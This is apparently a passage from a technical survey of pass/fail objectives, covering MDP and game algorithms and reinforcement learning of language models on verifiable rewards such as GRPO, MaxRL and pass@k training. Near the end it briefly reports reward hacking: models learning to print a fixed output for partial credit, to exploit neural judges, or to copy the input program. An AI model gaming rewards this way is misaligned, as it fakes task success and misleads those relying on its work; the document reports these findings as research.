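A minimum long-run average is easier to handle than a limit on total cost, even though no finite automaton can recognise it. Brázdil and colleagues show how to determine in polynomial time what an agent can achieve under either objective. The agent doesn't have to track a remaining budget, because no finite part of a run affects its long-run average. With a single reward, the satisfaction objective has the same two-step solution as patrolling. The designer finds the parts of the MDP where the agent can stay forever and earn at least the required average, then maximises the probability of reaching one of them.

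### Two rewards, memory and coin tosses

With a single reward, each objective has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never chooses at random. Brázdil and colleagues show that this may not hold with several rewards.

Their example for the expectation objective amounts to a robot that starts in a workshop, where it earns one point of type 1 per step. It can move to a warehouse, where it earns one point of type 2 per step, but it can't return. The designer wants an expected long-run average of at least 1/2 for each type.

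The robot can achieve this by tossing a coin at the start and then either staying in the workshop forever or moving to the warehouse. It has to remember the result, because if it tossed a coin at every step to decide whether to leave, it would eventually leave with probability 1, and its averages would be 0 and 1. Without a coin, it either leaves at some point or never does, so one of its averages is always 0. The robot needs both memory and randomness even to come close to 1/2 for both types, which contradicts a claim in earlier work. One bit of memory is always enough for the expectation objective if the robot can also update that bit at random.

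The satisfaction objective requires both averages to be at least 1/2 in the same run. The robot can't achieve this if the move is irreversible, because every run then has an average of 0 for one of the types. Suppose instead that it can go back and forth, and that each move takes one step without points. As in the conflict between workshop and dock, it can make its stays longer and longer, with one step in each place, then two in each, and so on. Both averages then approach 1/2 in every run.

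This policy again needs unlimited memory. A robot with finite memory either eventually stays in one place forever or spends a fixed share of its time moving, and in both cases at least one average falls below 1/2. But if the designer accepts averages of 0.49, a robot without memory can achieve them by leaving its current place with a small fixed probability at every step.

Tossing a coin once at the start would still meet the expectation objective in this version. But each run would average 1 for one type and 0 for the other, so none would meet the satisfaction objective.

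### A good average with a limited risk

An investor may want both a high expected profit and a small risk of losing money. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines these two objectives. In one of its examples, an investor maximises the expected long-run profit while ensuring that this profit is non-negative with probability at least 0.95.

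Suppose a safe investment earns 1 per year forever. An investor can switch from it to a risky one at any time but can't switch back. The risky investment earns 5 per year forever with probability 0.8 and loses 1 per year forever with probability 0.2, so its expected profit is 3.8 per year.

| Policy | Expected profit per year | Probability of no long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the safe investment | 1 | 1 |
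| Switch | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Toss a biased coin once and switch with probability 1/4 | 1.7 | 0.95 |

The third policy is the best one that meets the condition. The investor needs the coin to limit the risk to exactly 5%, and also has to remember having already decided. Someone who tossed the coin again every year would eventually switch, and the probability of avoiding a loss would fall to 0.8. So even with a single reward, the combined objective can require both memory and randomness, although neither objective alone requires either.

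If the investor must avoid a loss with probability 1, staying with the safe investment is best, and the policy needs neither. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this in general for a single reward. They call a required probability of 1 "qualitative" and any other level "quantitative", as in probabilistic verification.

With several rewards, the designer must also decide whether the conditions apply separately or together. Suppose a network has targets for high speed and low power consumption, with a required success rate of 80%. If the conditions apply separately, 20% of runs may miss the speed target and a different 20% may miss the power target, so as few as 60% may meet both. If they apply together, at least 80% of runs must meet both.

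Separate conditions are useful when the required probabilities differ. In another example from the paper, a premium download service promises an expected speed of 10 Mbps, with at least 5 Mbps for 95% of connections and at least 8 Mbps for 80%. The provider can rent extra servers to keep these promises, and maximises its expected income minus the rent. The known algorithm for separate conditions runs in time exponential in the number of rewards but polynomial in the size of the MDP. If all conditions must hold together, the running time is polynomial in both.

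## Keeping a discounted cost below a limit

A robot that has to finish its work on one battery charge can follow any plan that stays within the charge, even if another plan would use less energy. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, use this example to argue for keeping consumption within a limit instead of minimising it. They call this *satisficing*, a word that the economist Herbert Simon popularised for settling on a good enough option. A good enough plan may be easier to find than the best one, and it can also meet other goals that the plan with the lowest consumption might not.

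Their setting has an opponent and no probabilities. Two players move a token around a finite graph, and each state belongs to the player who chooses the next move there. Every move has a whole-number cost, and one player tries to keep the discounted total low while the other tries to raise it. Bansal (2020), in *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning*, gives the example of a robot that patrols a grid and occasionally recharges, while a second robot moves around and may get in its way. A strategy solves the satisficing problem if the total stays within the limit whatever the opponent does. Every run must therefore meet the limit, and there is no satisfaction probability to maximise.

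A discounted limit doesn't model battery use very well, because a unit of charge used at step 20 drains the battery as much as one used at step 1. An undiscounted budget would be a better model. Discounting makes more sense for money, because a later payment costs less in today's terms.

### Tracking the remaining allowance

Suppose each step costs 0 or 1, the discount factor is 1/2, and the total must be at most 1. The robot can keep track of its *allowance*, the most that the rest of the run may cost if discounting starts afresh at the next step. The allowance starts at 1 and changes after every step:

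new allowance = 2 × (old allowance − cost)

The doubling is needed because each later cost counts for twice as much once the next step becomes the starting point.

The discounted cost of the rest of a run is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so once the allowance reaches 2, the robot can no longer break the limit. If the allowance falls below 0, the robot has already broken the limit.

| Allowance | After a cost of 0 | After a cost of 1 |
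|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2, safe forever | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2, limit broken |

Adding the memory states "safe" and "broken" makes this a finite automaton that accepts every run that never enters "broken". LTL can express the same property as ¬cost ∨ X G ¬cost, where "cost" marks a step that costs 1. The formula means that either the first step costs 0 or all later steps do. The numerical objective has become a *safety* property, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

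If the total must be strictly less than 1, the property changes. A cost of 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step adds up to exactly 1, which is no longer allowed. The robot must incur no cost at the first step and at least one later step, so the property now includes an "eventually". Bansal and colleagues show that, for every discount factor, an "at most" limit gives a safety property, while a "less than" limit gives a property that a run satisfies after finitely many steps or not at all.

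The example also shows how little such a limit restricts later behaviour. After a first step with a cost of 0, the robot may incur a cost of 1 at every later step.

### Why 1/2 works and 0.99 doesn't

The construction works for any discount factor 1/d, where d is a whole number of at least 2. If the limit is a fraction with denominator q and all costs are whole numbers, the allowance is always a multiple of 1/q, because subtracting a whole number and multiplying by d can't produce a larger denominator. Only allowances between the lowest and highest possible remaining totals matter, and that range contains finitely many multiples of 1/q.

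With a discount factor of 2/3, the robot has to multiply what is left of the allowance by 3/2 instead, and the rest of a run can now cost up to 3. If the costs are 0, 1, 0, 1, the allowance goes from 1 to 3/2, 3/4, 9/8 and 3/16. If the first step costs 0, the denominator doubles at every step, so the allowance never returns to an earlier value. But the robot can keep the allowance between 0 and 3 forever by choosing suitable costs, so the allowance can take infinitely many values while it remains undecided whether the total cost will stay below the limit.

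A finite automaton can't distinguish infinitely many allowances, so it must treat some of them alike. Suppose it treats 3/4 and 9/8 alike. If the robot then incurs a cost of 1 and no cost afterwards, it exceeds the limit in the first case but not in the second, yet the automaton accepts both runs or rejects both. The same problem arises for any two allowances between 0 and 3, because some continuation has a total between them. Therefore, no finite automaton can recognise "a total of at most 1" with this discount factor.

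Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi (2018), in *Comparator automata in quantitative verification*, studied *comparator automata*, which read two sequences of costs side by side and determine which has the higher discounted total. They proved the general theorem that, for rational discount factors, this comparison is omega-regular exactly when the inverse of the discount factor is an integer. (In these papers, "discount factor" means the inverse, so their "integer discount factor" of 2 is 1/2 in the usual notation.) The 2021 paper extended the construction to comparisons with any fixed rational limit. Boker and Henzinger (2014), in *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata*, had found the same condition for a related problem, making automata that compute discounted sums deterministic.

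For other discount factors, automata still exist for some limits. With costs of 0 or 1 and a factor of 2/3, for example, every run has a total of at most 3, and a run has a total of at most 0 exactly when all its costs are 0. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) therefore overstates the theorem in saying that no limit works for such factors. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) states more carefully that automata exist for *every* rational limit if and only if the inverse of the discount factor is an integer. Which individual limits work for other factors is an open problem.

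The largest discount factor that qualifies is 1/2. The common choice 0.99 doesn't qualify, because its inverse is about 1.0101. This is a serious restriction, because with a factor of 1/2 all steps after the first ten carry about 0.1% of the total weight, compared with about 90% for 0.99.

A limit on discounted cost, like a minimum long-run average, is a yes/no property that a finite automaton can't always recognise. For example, "the discounted cost is at most 1" is a safety property for every discount factor, but it is omega-regular when the factor is 1/2 and not when it is 2/3.

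### The cost of finding the exact optimum

*Value iteration* is the standard way to find the best total a player can guarantee. It solves the game for one step, uses the result to solve it for two steps, and so on. For qualifying discount factors, Bansal and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed for the exact optimum grows in proportion to the number of states. The fractions also get longer each round. If a game has ten times as many states and moves, their bound on the computing time is a thousand times as high.

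Asking only whether the player can meet the limit doesn't by itself make the problem much easier. Value iteration can stop as soon as the limit lies outside the range that could still contain the optimal cost. But if the limit is close to the optimal cost, this takes about as long as finding that cost.

The automaton saves time. The designer combines it with the game, so that each new state records both the token's position and the allowance. The player now only has to stay out of "broken", and standard algorithms solve such games in time proportional to their size, so a game with ten times as many states and moves takes only about ten times as long to solve. However, making the costs ten times as large also makes the automaton about ten times as large, whereas value iteration is affected only by the extra digit.

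Bansal and colleagues ran their experiments on 291 games, which they built from a standard collection of temporal logic specifications with randomly assigned costs. The games had between 3 and more than 50,000 states. With a discount factor of 1/2, value iteration solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the automaton method also solved much larger ones. On a series of games that doubled in size, the automaton method's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. It also took about the same time for every limit, while the version of value iteration that stops early slowed down sharply when the limit was near the optimum.

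The comparison somewhat disadvantages value iteration by requiring it to find the exact optimum. With a discount factor of 1/2 and costs of up to 5, thirty rounds bring its estimate within 0.00000001 of the optimum, however large the game is. A designer who can accept that error can use value iteration on large games too.

### Adding a temporal goal

Limits are also easier to combine with logical requirements. Suppose each visit to the dock costs 1, everything else is free, and the robot must visit the dock infinitely often. As in the example with two letters, no strategy is optimal, because the robot can always lower its cost by delaying its first visit. But if the discount factor is 1/2 and the limit is 1, the robot only has to stay away for the first step. Its allowance is then 2, which is enough to visit the dock at every step from then on. Even with a limit of 0.001, staying away for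 eleven steps is enough.

In general, the designer can combine the game with one automaton for the limit and another for the temporal goal. The result is a *parity game*, in which the winner depends on which states recur forever. This works for every omega-regular goal, but only for discount factors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

Bansal and colleagues (2022) explain why these factors are a problem in practice. Their example is a robot that collects items in a grocery store and should keep its distance from a person who is also moving. With a discount factor of 1/2 or less, the robot goes for the nearest reward and can get trapped by the person.

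They therefore construct approximate automata for some higher factors, including 2/3, 0.8 and 0.89. Each automaton rounds the running total of rewards down at every step, so it needs only finitely many values. Rounding down can't overstate the total, so every run the automaton accepts earns the required reward, but it may reject runs that only just earn enough. With a factor of 2/3 and the precision used in the experiments, the error is less than 0.75. If the method finds no strategy, the designer learns only that the opponent can keep the reward below the required level plus 0.75.

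The tests covered 20 grocery problems and 7 with a robot arm at a conveyor belt. The largest had 60,540 states, not counting the memory for the rewards. The method solved almost all the problems within the 750-second time limit. Bansal and colleagues report that the grocery robot could look further ahead and avoid the trap when the discount factor was higher, though they give no figures.

Even a discount factor of 0.89 is well below 0.99. The closest factor to 0.99 that the method covers is about 0.992, and the size bound for the automaton at that factor is about 250 times the bound at 0.89.

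### Chance instead of an opponent

Bertrand and colleagues apply the same idea to MDPs with known probabilities. They again pair each state with the allowance, so the designer can compute the highest probability of keeping a discounted cost within a limit, or of earning at least a given discounted reward. They describe this as maximising an expected *utility*, which here is the indicator payoff. Earlier algorithms either ended the run after a fixed number of steps or left cases close to the limit undecided.

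Their *categorizer automaton* can also handle several limits at once, for example to assign different utilities to losses, moderate gains and large gains. Tracking a separate allowance for each limit throughout would make the automaton exponentially large, but this is unnecessary because the allowances quickly move apart. With a discount factor of 1/2 and costs of 0 or 1, the allowances for limits of 1 and 1.5 are 0.5 apart at the start and 4 apart after three steps. Undecided allowances all lie between 0 and 2, so at most one of the two limits is undecided by then. The automaton soon needs to track only one allowance, and its size grows in proportion to the number of limits.

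The computing time still depends on the size of the rewards rather than their number of digits. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard even with a discount factor of 1/2. Doubling the rewards at each step cancels the discounting, so the problem includes the game of hitting an exact total that made undiscounted budgets hard.

This method cannot handle discount factors such as 0.99. A second paper, *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026), covers every rational factor but mostly deals with processes that have no decisions left to make, such as an MDP with a fixed finite-memory policy. For these, it shows how to compute, to any desired precision, the probability of exceeding a limit.

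The obvious method is to examine the first n steps and add up the probabilities of the runs that are certain to end above the limit and of those certain to end below it. The undecided probability shrinks as n grows but may not approach 0, because a run whose total equals the limit exactly is never decided. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compute the probability of an exact hit separately. They prove that exact hits in which the allowance takes infinitely many values have total probability 0. A finite automaton can recognise all the other exact hits, though not the whole property.

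Some totals can be hit exactly only by a policy with unlimited memory. Suppose the discount factor is 2/3, the first step is free, and the agent then chooses a cost of 0 or 1 at every step. It can make the total exactly 1 by always choosing a cost that keeps the allowance between 0 and 3. But the allowance never repeats, so any policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0. Computing the highest probability of an exact hit over all policies was still an open problem in September 2026. This problem includes the older question of whether any sequence of given costs adds up to a given total under a given discount factor.

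*Generalized Bidding Games* (2026) considers games with both chance and an opponent, where a player maximises the probability that the discounted reward reaches a fixed level. In these games too, the best strategy may depend on the reward collected so far.

### Learning to stay within the limit

All these methods require a known model. For an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities, adding a limit can make the problem harder. Minimizing discounted cost has a PAC guarantee, but keeping it at most 1 doesn't, at least in the example with a discount factor of 1/2. Yang and colleagues proved that only finitary formulas have such a guarantee, and the formula for this requirement, ¬cost ∨ X G ¬cost, isn't finitary. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at the first step must avoid all later costs, and no fixed number of cost-free steps is enough to show that it will.

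Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and another cost of 1 a thousand steps later. The second adds almost nothing to the discounted total, but if the first already reaches the limit, the second takes the total over it. A learner can therefore find a policy whose expected discounted cost is almost the lowest possible but that exceeds the limit in every run.

A small tolerance solves this problem. Suppose the designer wants every total of at most 1 to pass and every total above 1.01 to fail, and accepts either result for totals in between. The designer then only needs to check whether the first eight steps cost at most 1, because the later steps can add at most 1/128 in total. This requirement is finitary, so it has a PAC guarantee. Bertrand and colleagues suggest a similar tolerance as a possible way to build automata for discount factors like 0.99.

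## Training language models on pass/fail checks

A language model answers a maths problem by writing one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time until it finishes or reaches a length limit, so every run ends. A program then checks the result. It may compare the final answer with a stored solution, run code on a set of tests, or pass a proof to a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts only valid proofs. In the simplest version, the answer earns a reward of 1 if the program accepts it and 0 otherwise. Researchers call training on rewards from such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

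The reward is an indicator payoff, so the expected reward on one prompt is the probability of passing. The reward arrives once, at the end, so discounting is unnecessary and the problems of endless runs don't arise. But one model has to answer many prompts, and training that makes it better at some can make it worse at others.

A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a box so that a program could compare it with the correct answer. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code on test cases. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

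The reward also included an equally weighted part for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, so it wasn't purely pass/fail. But the training algorithm only uses differences in reward between answers to the same question, so this part has no effect once every answer has the right format. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs. It did use them to score helpfulness, for which no simple check exists.

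The approach was still standard in 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports generating large numbers of tasks with reference solutions and automatic checks. It describes no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all the gains to better tasks and data.

### One check, several objectives

Suppose model A passes two prompts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and model B passes them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.45. The check is the same for both models, but there are several ways to combine the two probabilities:

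| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of passing | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Average logarithm of the probability | −1.20 | −0.75 |
| Average chance of at least one success in four attempts | 0.67 | 0.92 |

A is better by the first measure and B by the other two. Each row corresponds to a yes/no event. The first is the probability of passing a randomly chosen prompt. The second ranks models by the probability of passing both prompts with one attempt at each, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. That probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.225 for B. The third is called *pass@4*. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a prompt that the model passes with probability p.

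Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training algorithms increase the average of h(p) over all prompts, where p is the model's probability of passing a prompt and h is some increasing function. With a single prompt, every such h ranks models the same way. With several prompts, a model that passes all of them with probability 1 is best under every h. The choice of h matters when the model can't reach that point, or when training stops before it does.

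### How an algorithm determines the function

The algorithms that Davis and Recht study share three steps:

1. Choose a prompt and let the model write several answers.
2. Check the answers and give each one a number, its *advantage*, which depends on its own result and on those of the others.
3. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

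Designers usually justify their choice of advantages as a way to reduce random noise in training. Davis and Recht show that this choice also determines h.

If the advantage is simply the reward, as in the classic algorithm REINFORCE, the average adjustment is in the direction that increases p fastest, so h(p) = p. DeepSeek used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a large group, the effect is as follows:

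1. After subtraction, a correct answer has 1 − p and a wrong one −p. This reduces noise but leaves the average adjustment unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so pushing all of them up or down equally has no effect on average.
2. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)).
3. Division therefore multiplies the adjustment for this prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)).
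4. The function with this slope is h(p) = 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO increases the average of that function. (This leaves out some safeguards in the full algorithm, such as a limit on the size of each change.)

The slope of h is the prompt's *weight*, which is how much the objective rises per unit of pass probability. GRPO's weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. A small increase in p near 0.01 therefore raises GRPO's objective about five times as much as an equal increase near 0.5.

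*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives the same function and extends the method to other algorithms. For example, h changes again when developers multiply GRPO's adjustments by the share of wrong answers, as some do to reduce the weight of prompts the model can already solve.

| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | at 0.1 | at 0.5 | at 0.9 | Better model |
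|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | A |
| GRPO times the share of wrong answers | arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)) | 9.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | B |
| Training only on correct answers | log p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | B |
| Training for pass@4 | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.004 | B |

GRPO gives extra weight to hard prompts, but A still scores higher under it, with an average of 1.571 compared with 1.521 for B. GRPO gives easy prompts the same extra weight, so A's pass rate of 0.9 makes up for its pass rate of 0.1.

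### Easy and hard prompts under GRPO

*What Broke & Why* (2026) says GRPO concentrates on prompts that are "almost decided" and nearly ignores contested ones. This is true of the weight per unit of improvement but misleading about total effort.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a prompt and seven are correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one gets 0.38. If four of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one −1. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3 in the first group and 8 in the second. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so the division raises the first group's total from 44% to 66% of the second's.

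*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a prompt's total effect is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and to p(1 − p) without it. Both are largest at p = 0.5, but the effect with the division falls more slowly as p approaches 0 or 1. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, omits the division, so it returns to h(p) = p. It also corrects a separate flaw in GRPO. GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so it penalises long wrong answers less per token.

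These formulas assume large groups. If p = 0.01 and the model writes 16 answers, there is about an 85% chance that all of them are wrong. The rewards are then equal, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that on a hard prompt, the groups that do affect training contain at least one success, so their mean reward overstates the model's real pass probability. This makes a correct answer look less unusual than it is. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

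### Training on the logarithm

The logarithm gives the hardest prompts far more weight than GRPO does. Davis and Recht describe a simple algorithm for maximising the logarithm, which samples answers to each prompt until a fixed number are correct, then trains only on those. A prompt that needs a thousand attempts per success therefore has as much influence as one that needs two. This takes a lot of computation, most of which goes into wrong answers that the algorithm discards.

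*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes MaxRL, an approximation that takes less compute. The model writes a fixed number N of answers to each prompt. REINFORCE adds up the adjustments from the correct answers and divides by N, while MaxRL divides the same sum by the number of correct answers, so a prompt with one correct answer in 16 counts as much as a prompt with eight.

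To see what this maximises, one can write the logarithm as an endless sum:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, so maximising log p means improving pass@k for every k at once, with weight 1/k. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, with N answers per prompt, dividing by the number of correct answers maximises the first N terms on average. With N = 1, only −(1 − p) remains, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. With N = 16, the weight of a prompt at p = 0.01 is about 15, well below the 100 for the full logarithm. More answers per prompt reduce the noise in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but in MaxRL they also change the objective.

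In their largest experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 50,000 maths prompts for 1,000 steps, with 16 answers per prompt. They tested the models on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks when the models had a single attempt. When they had many attempts, MaxRL beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k.

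Training with GRPO also pushed the pass probabilities of individual prompts towards 0 and 1, whereas MaxRL kept them more spread out. GRPO therefore tended to produce models like A, which succeed reliably on some prompts and almost never on others.

MaxRL isn't always faster than GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a model with 360 million parameters improved more slowly at first with MaxRL. MaxRL overtook GRPO after about 30 passes through the data and reached a higher peak.

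Tajwar and colleagues regard the logarithm as the principled choice because it is the standard objective for training a model to reproduce known correct answers. Davis and Recht note that the analogy is exact only if each prompt has a single correct answer, and a maths problem usually has many correct solutions. They see no general reason to prefer any h to the plain average, though they acknowledge that h may affect how training proceeds. The experiments fit both positions. The logarithm helped these models within a limited training budget, but that doesn't establish that a user should want to optimise it.

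Other methods have adopted the objective, including *ANCORA* (2026), in which a model also learns to pose its own problems. It uses groups of eight answers, and when only one answer in a group succeeds, that answer gets eight times its usual weight.

### Training for several attempts

Pass@k suits tasks where a program can still check the answers after training. A programmer with a good set of tests can ask for eight programs and keep one that passes. Without a checker, a user wouldn't know which of the eight answers is right.

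Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, use pass@k as the reward. They divide a model's answers into groups of k and give every answer in a group a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. A wrong answer can earn a reward, so training penalizes the model less for trying something unusual. They also derive a formula for the average over all possible groups, so that training doesn't depend on one particular grouping.

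With k = 8, this training puts most effort into prompts that the model passes about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary training. Chen and colleagues tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of logic, arithmetic and other puzzles. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@k, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 |
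| Pass@1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 |

For the smaller model, pass@k training worked better than ordinary training even at pass@1, and following it with ordinary training gave a much larger gain. On cryptography puzzles, this second phase raised pass@1 from 14.0% to 96.9%. The larger model gained little. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reports a similar pattern with a different method. On hard tasks where ordinary training stalled, training for pass@k let the model keep improving, and gradually lowering k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

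Chen and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, because of this division, the method optimizes the arcsine of the square root of pass@k rather than pass@k itself.

In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that pass@k training can make single attempts worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 500 others. Averaged over five runs, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% over 500 steps, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The fall in pass@1 was well outside the margin of error.

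Average pass@8 can rise while average pass@1 falls, even though the two always rise together on any single prompt. Barakat and colleagues attribute this to interference between prompts. All prompts share the same model, so a change that helps with one can hurt another, and pass@8 gives almost no weight to prompts that the model usually passes. If the pass probability of an easy prompt falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its pass@8 falls by less than 0.001. If the same change raises the pass probability of a hard prompt from 0.05 to 0.10, that prompt's pass@8 rises from 0.34 to 0.57. The change raises average pass@8 considerably but lowers the average probability of passing with one attempt.

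Barakat and colleagues measured this conflict by comparing the directions of adjustment that would improve pass@1 and pass@8 fastest. At the start of training, the directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of +0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the end, the similarity was −0.25, so improving one metric tended to worsen the other.

Differences in pass rates before training may explain why Chen and colleagues saw gains where Barakat and colleagues saw a loss. The puzzle models passed few prompts before training, so their pass rates could not fall far, while the maths model already passed 70%.

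### All the tests or a share of them

A programming problem usually comes with several tests. The reward can be the fraction of tests the program passes, or it can be 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. With ten tests, the expected fraction is the average of ten probabilities: the probability of passing at least one test, at least two, and so on up to all ten. The expected all-or-nothing reward is only the last of these, the probability of passing all ten.

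The two rewards can rank models differently. Suppose one model always writes a program that passes nine of ten tests, while another writes a program that passes all ten half the time and one that passes none otherwise. The first model passes a larger share of the tests on average, 0.9 compared with 0.5, but only the second ever solves the problem.

As with margins, the main argument for partial credit is that it guides the model before its first full success. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested this on problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, with everything except the reward held constant. RLOO, one of their two algorithms, compares each answer with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

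| Model and algorithm | All tests: pass@1 | Share: pass@1 | All tests: pass@16 | Share: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With the first model and GRPO, partial credit sped up early progress, but the advantage disappeared. On the training problems, the two rewards led to the same result for 97% of tasks, and the remaining 97 tasks were split almost evenly. Partial credit thus didn't teach the model to solve a separate set of problems that it couldn't learn to solve with all-or-nothing training. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training.

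Li and colleagues looked for the cause in 392 tasks where none of the model's programs passed every test. They found that one small training adjustment based on partial credit hardly increased the probability of a known correct program, on average.

The reason seems to be that a program can pass many tests without being close to correct. In one task, a brute-force solution passed 84% of the tests before it became too slow, while a program with a better approach and a small bug scored lower. Li and colleagues had another language model sort the failed programs into those that needed a small fix and those with the wrong approach. In 116 of the 318 tasks that had both types, the best-scoring program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best one that needed only a small fix. The sorting depends on a language model's judgement, but the direct measurement of the training adjustment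 doesn't, and it supports the same conclusion.

Partial credit can also let the model earn reward easily without solving the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program earned a reward of 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong output. The model learned to write programs that printed a fixed text, such as "0", regardless of the problem. It solved fewer problems than a model trained without the partial reward.

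Lean can provide more precise partial credit for proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards for individual steps, based partly on where Lean finds the first error. Lean checks that a step is valid, though a valid step may still not help complete the proof.

Some tasks have no natural pass mark. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to such tasks by treating a graded score as a set of pass/fail checks, one for each possible threshold. The expected score is the average probability of exceeding a threshold. Its method, TailRL, maximises the average logarithm of these probabilities instead, so it gives more weight to high scores that the model rarely reaches.

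In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to make C++ programs faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speed-up for a correct one, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the original, so more than 98% of its programs were correct but the average reward was just below 1. With TailRL, the average reward reached 2.92. The best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with slightly under 1 for the other two methods.

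GRPO and RLOO thus did worse even at average reward, which RLOO is designed to maximise. As with the shuttle robot that learned better from margins, a different objective helped the model find a policy that also did better on the original objective. But the TailRL model's programs were incorrect more often. Someone who could try only one program, with no tests to check it, might still prefer the model that copies.

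## A modest yes/no goal given to an agent that maximises its probability

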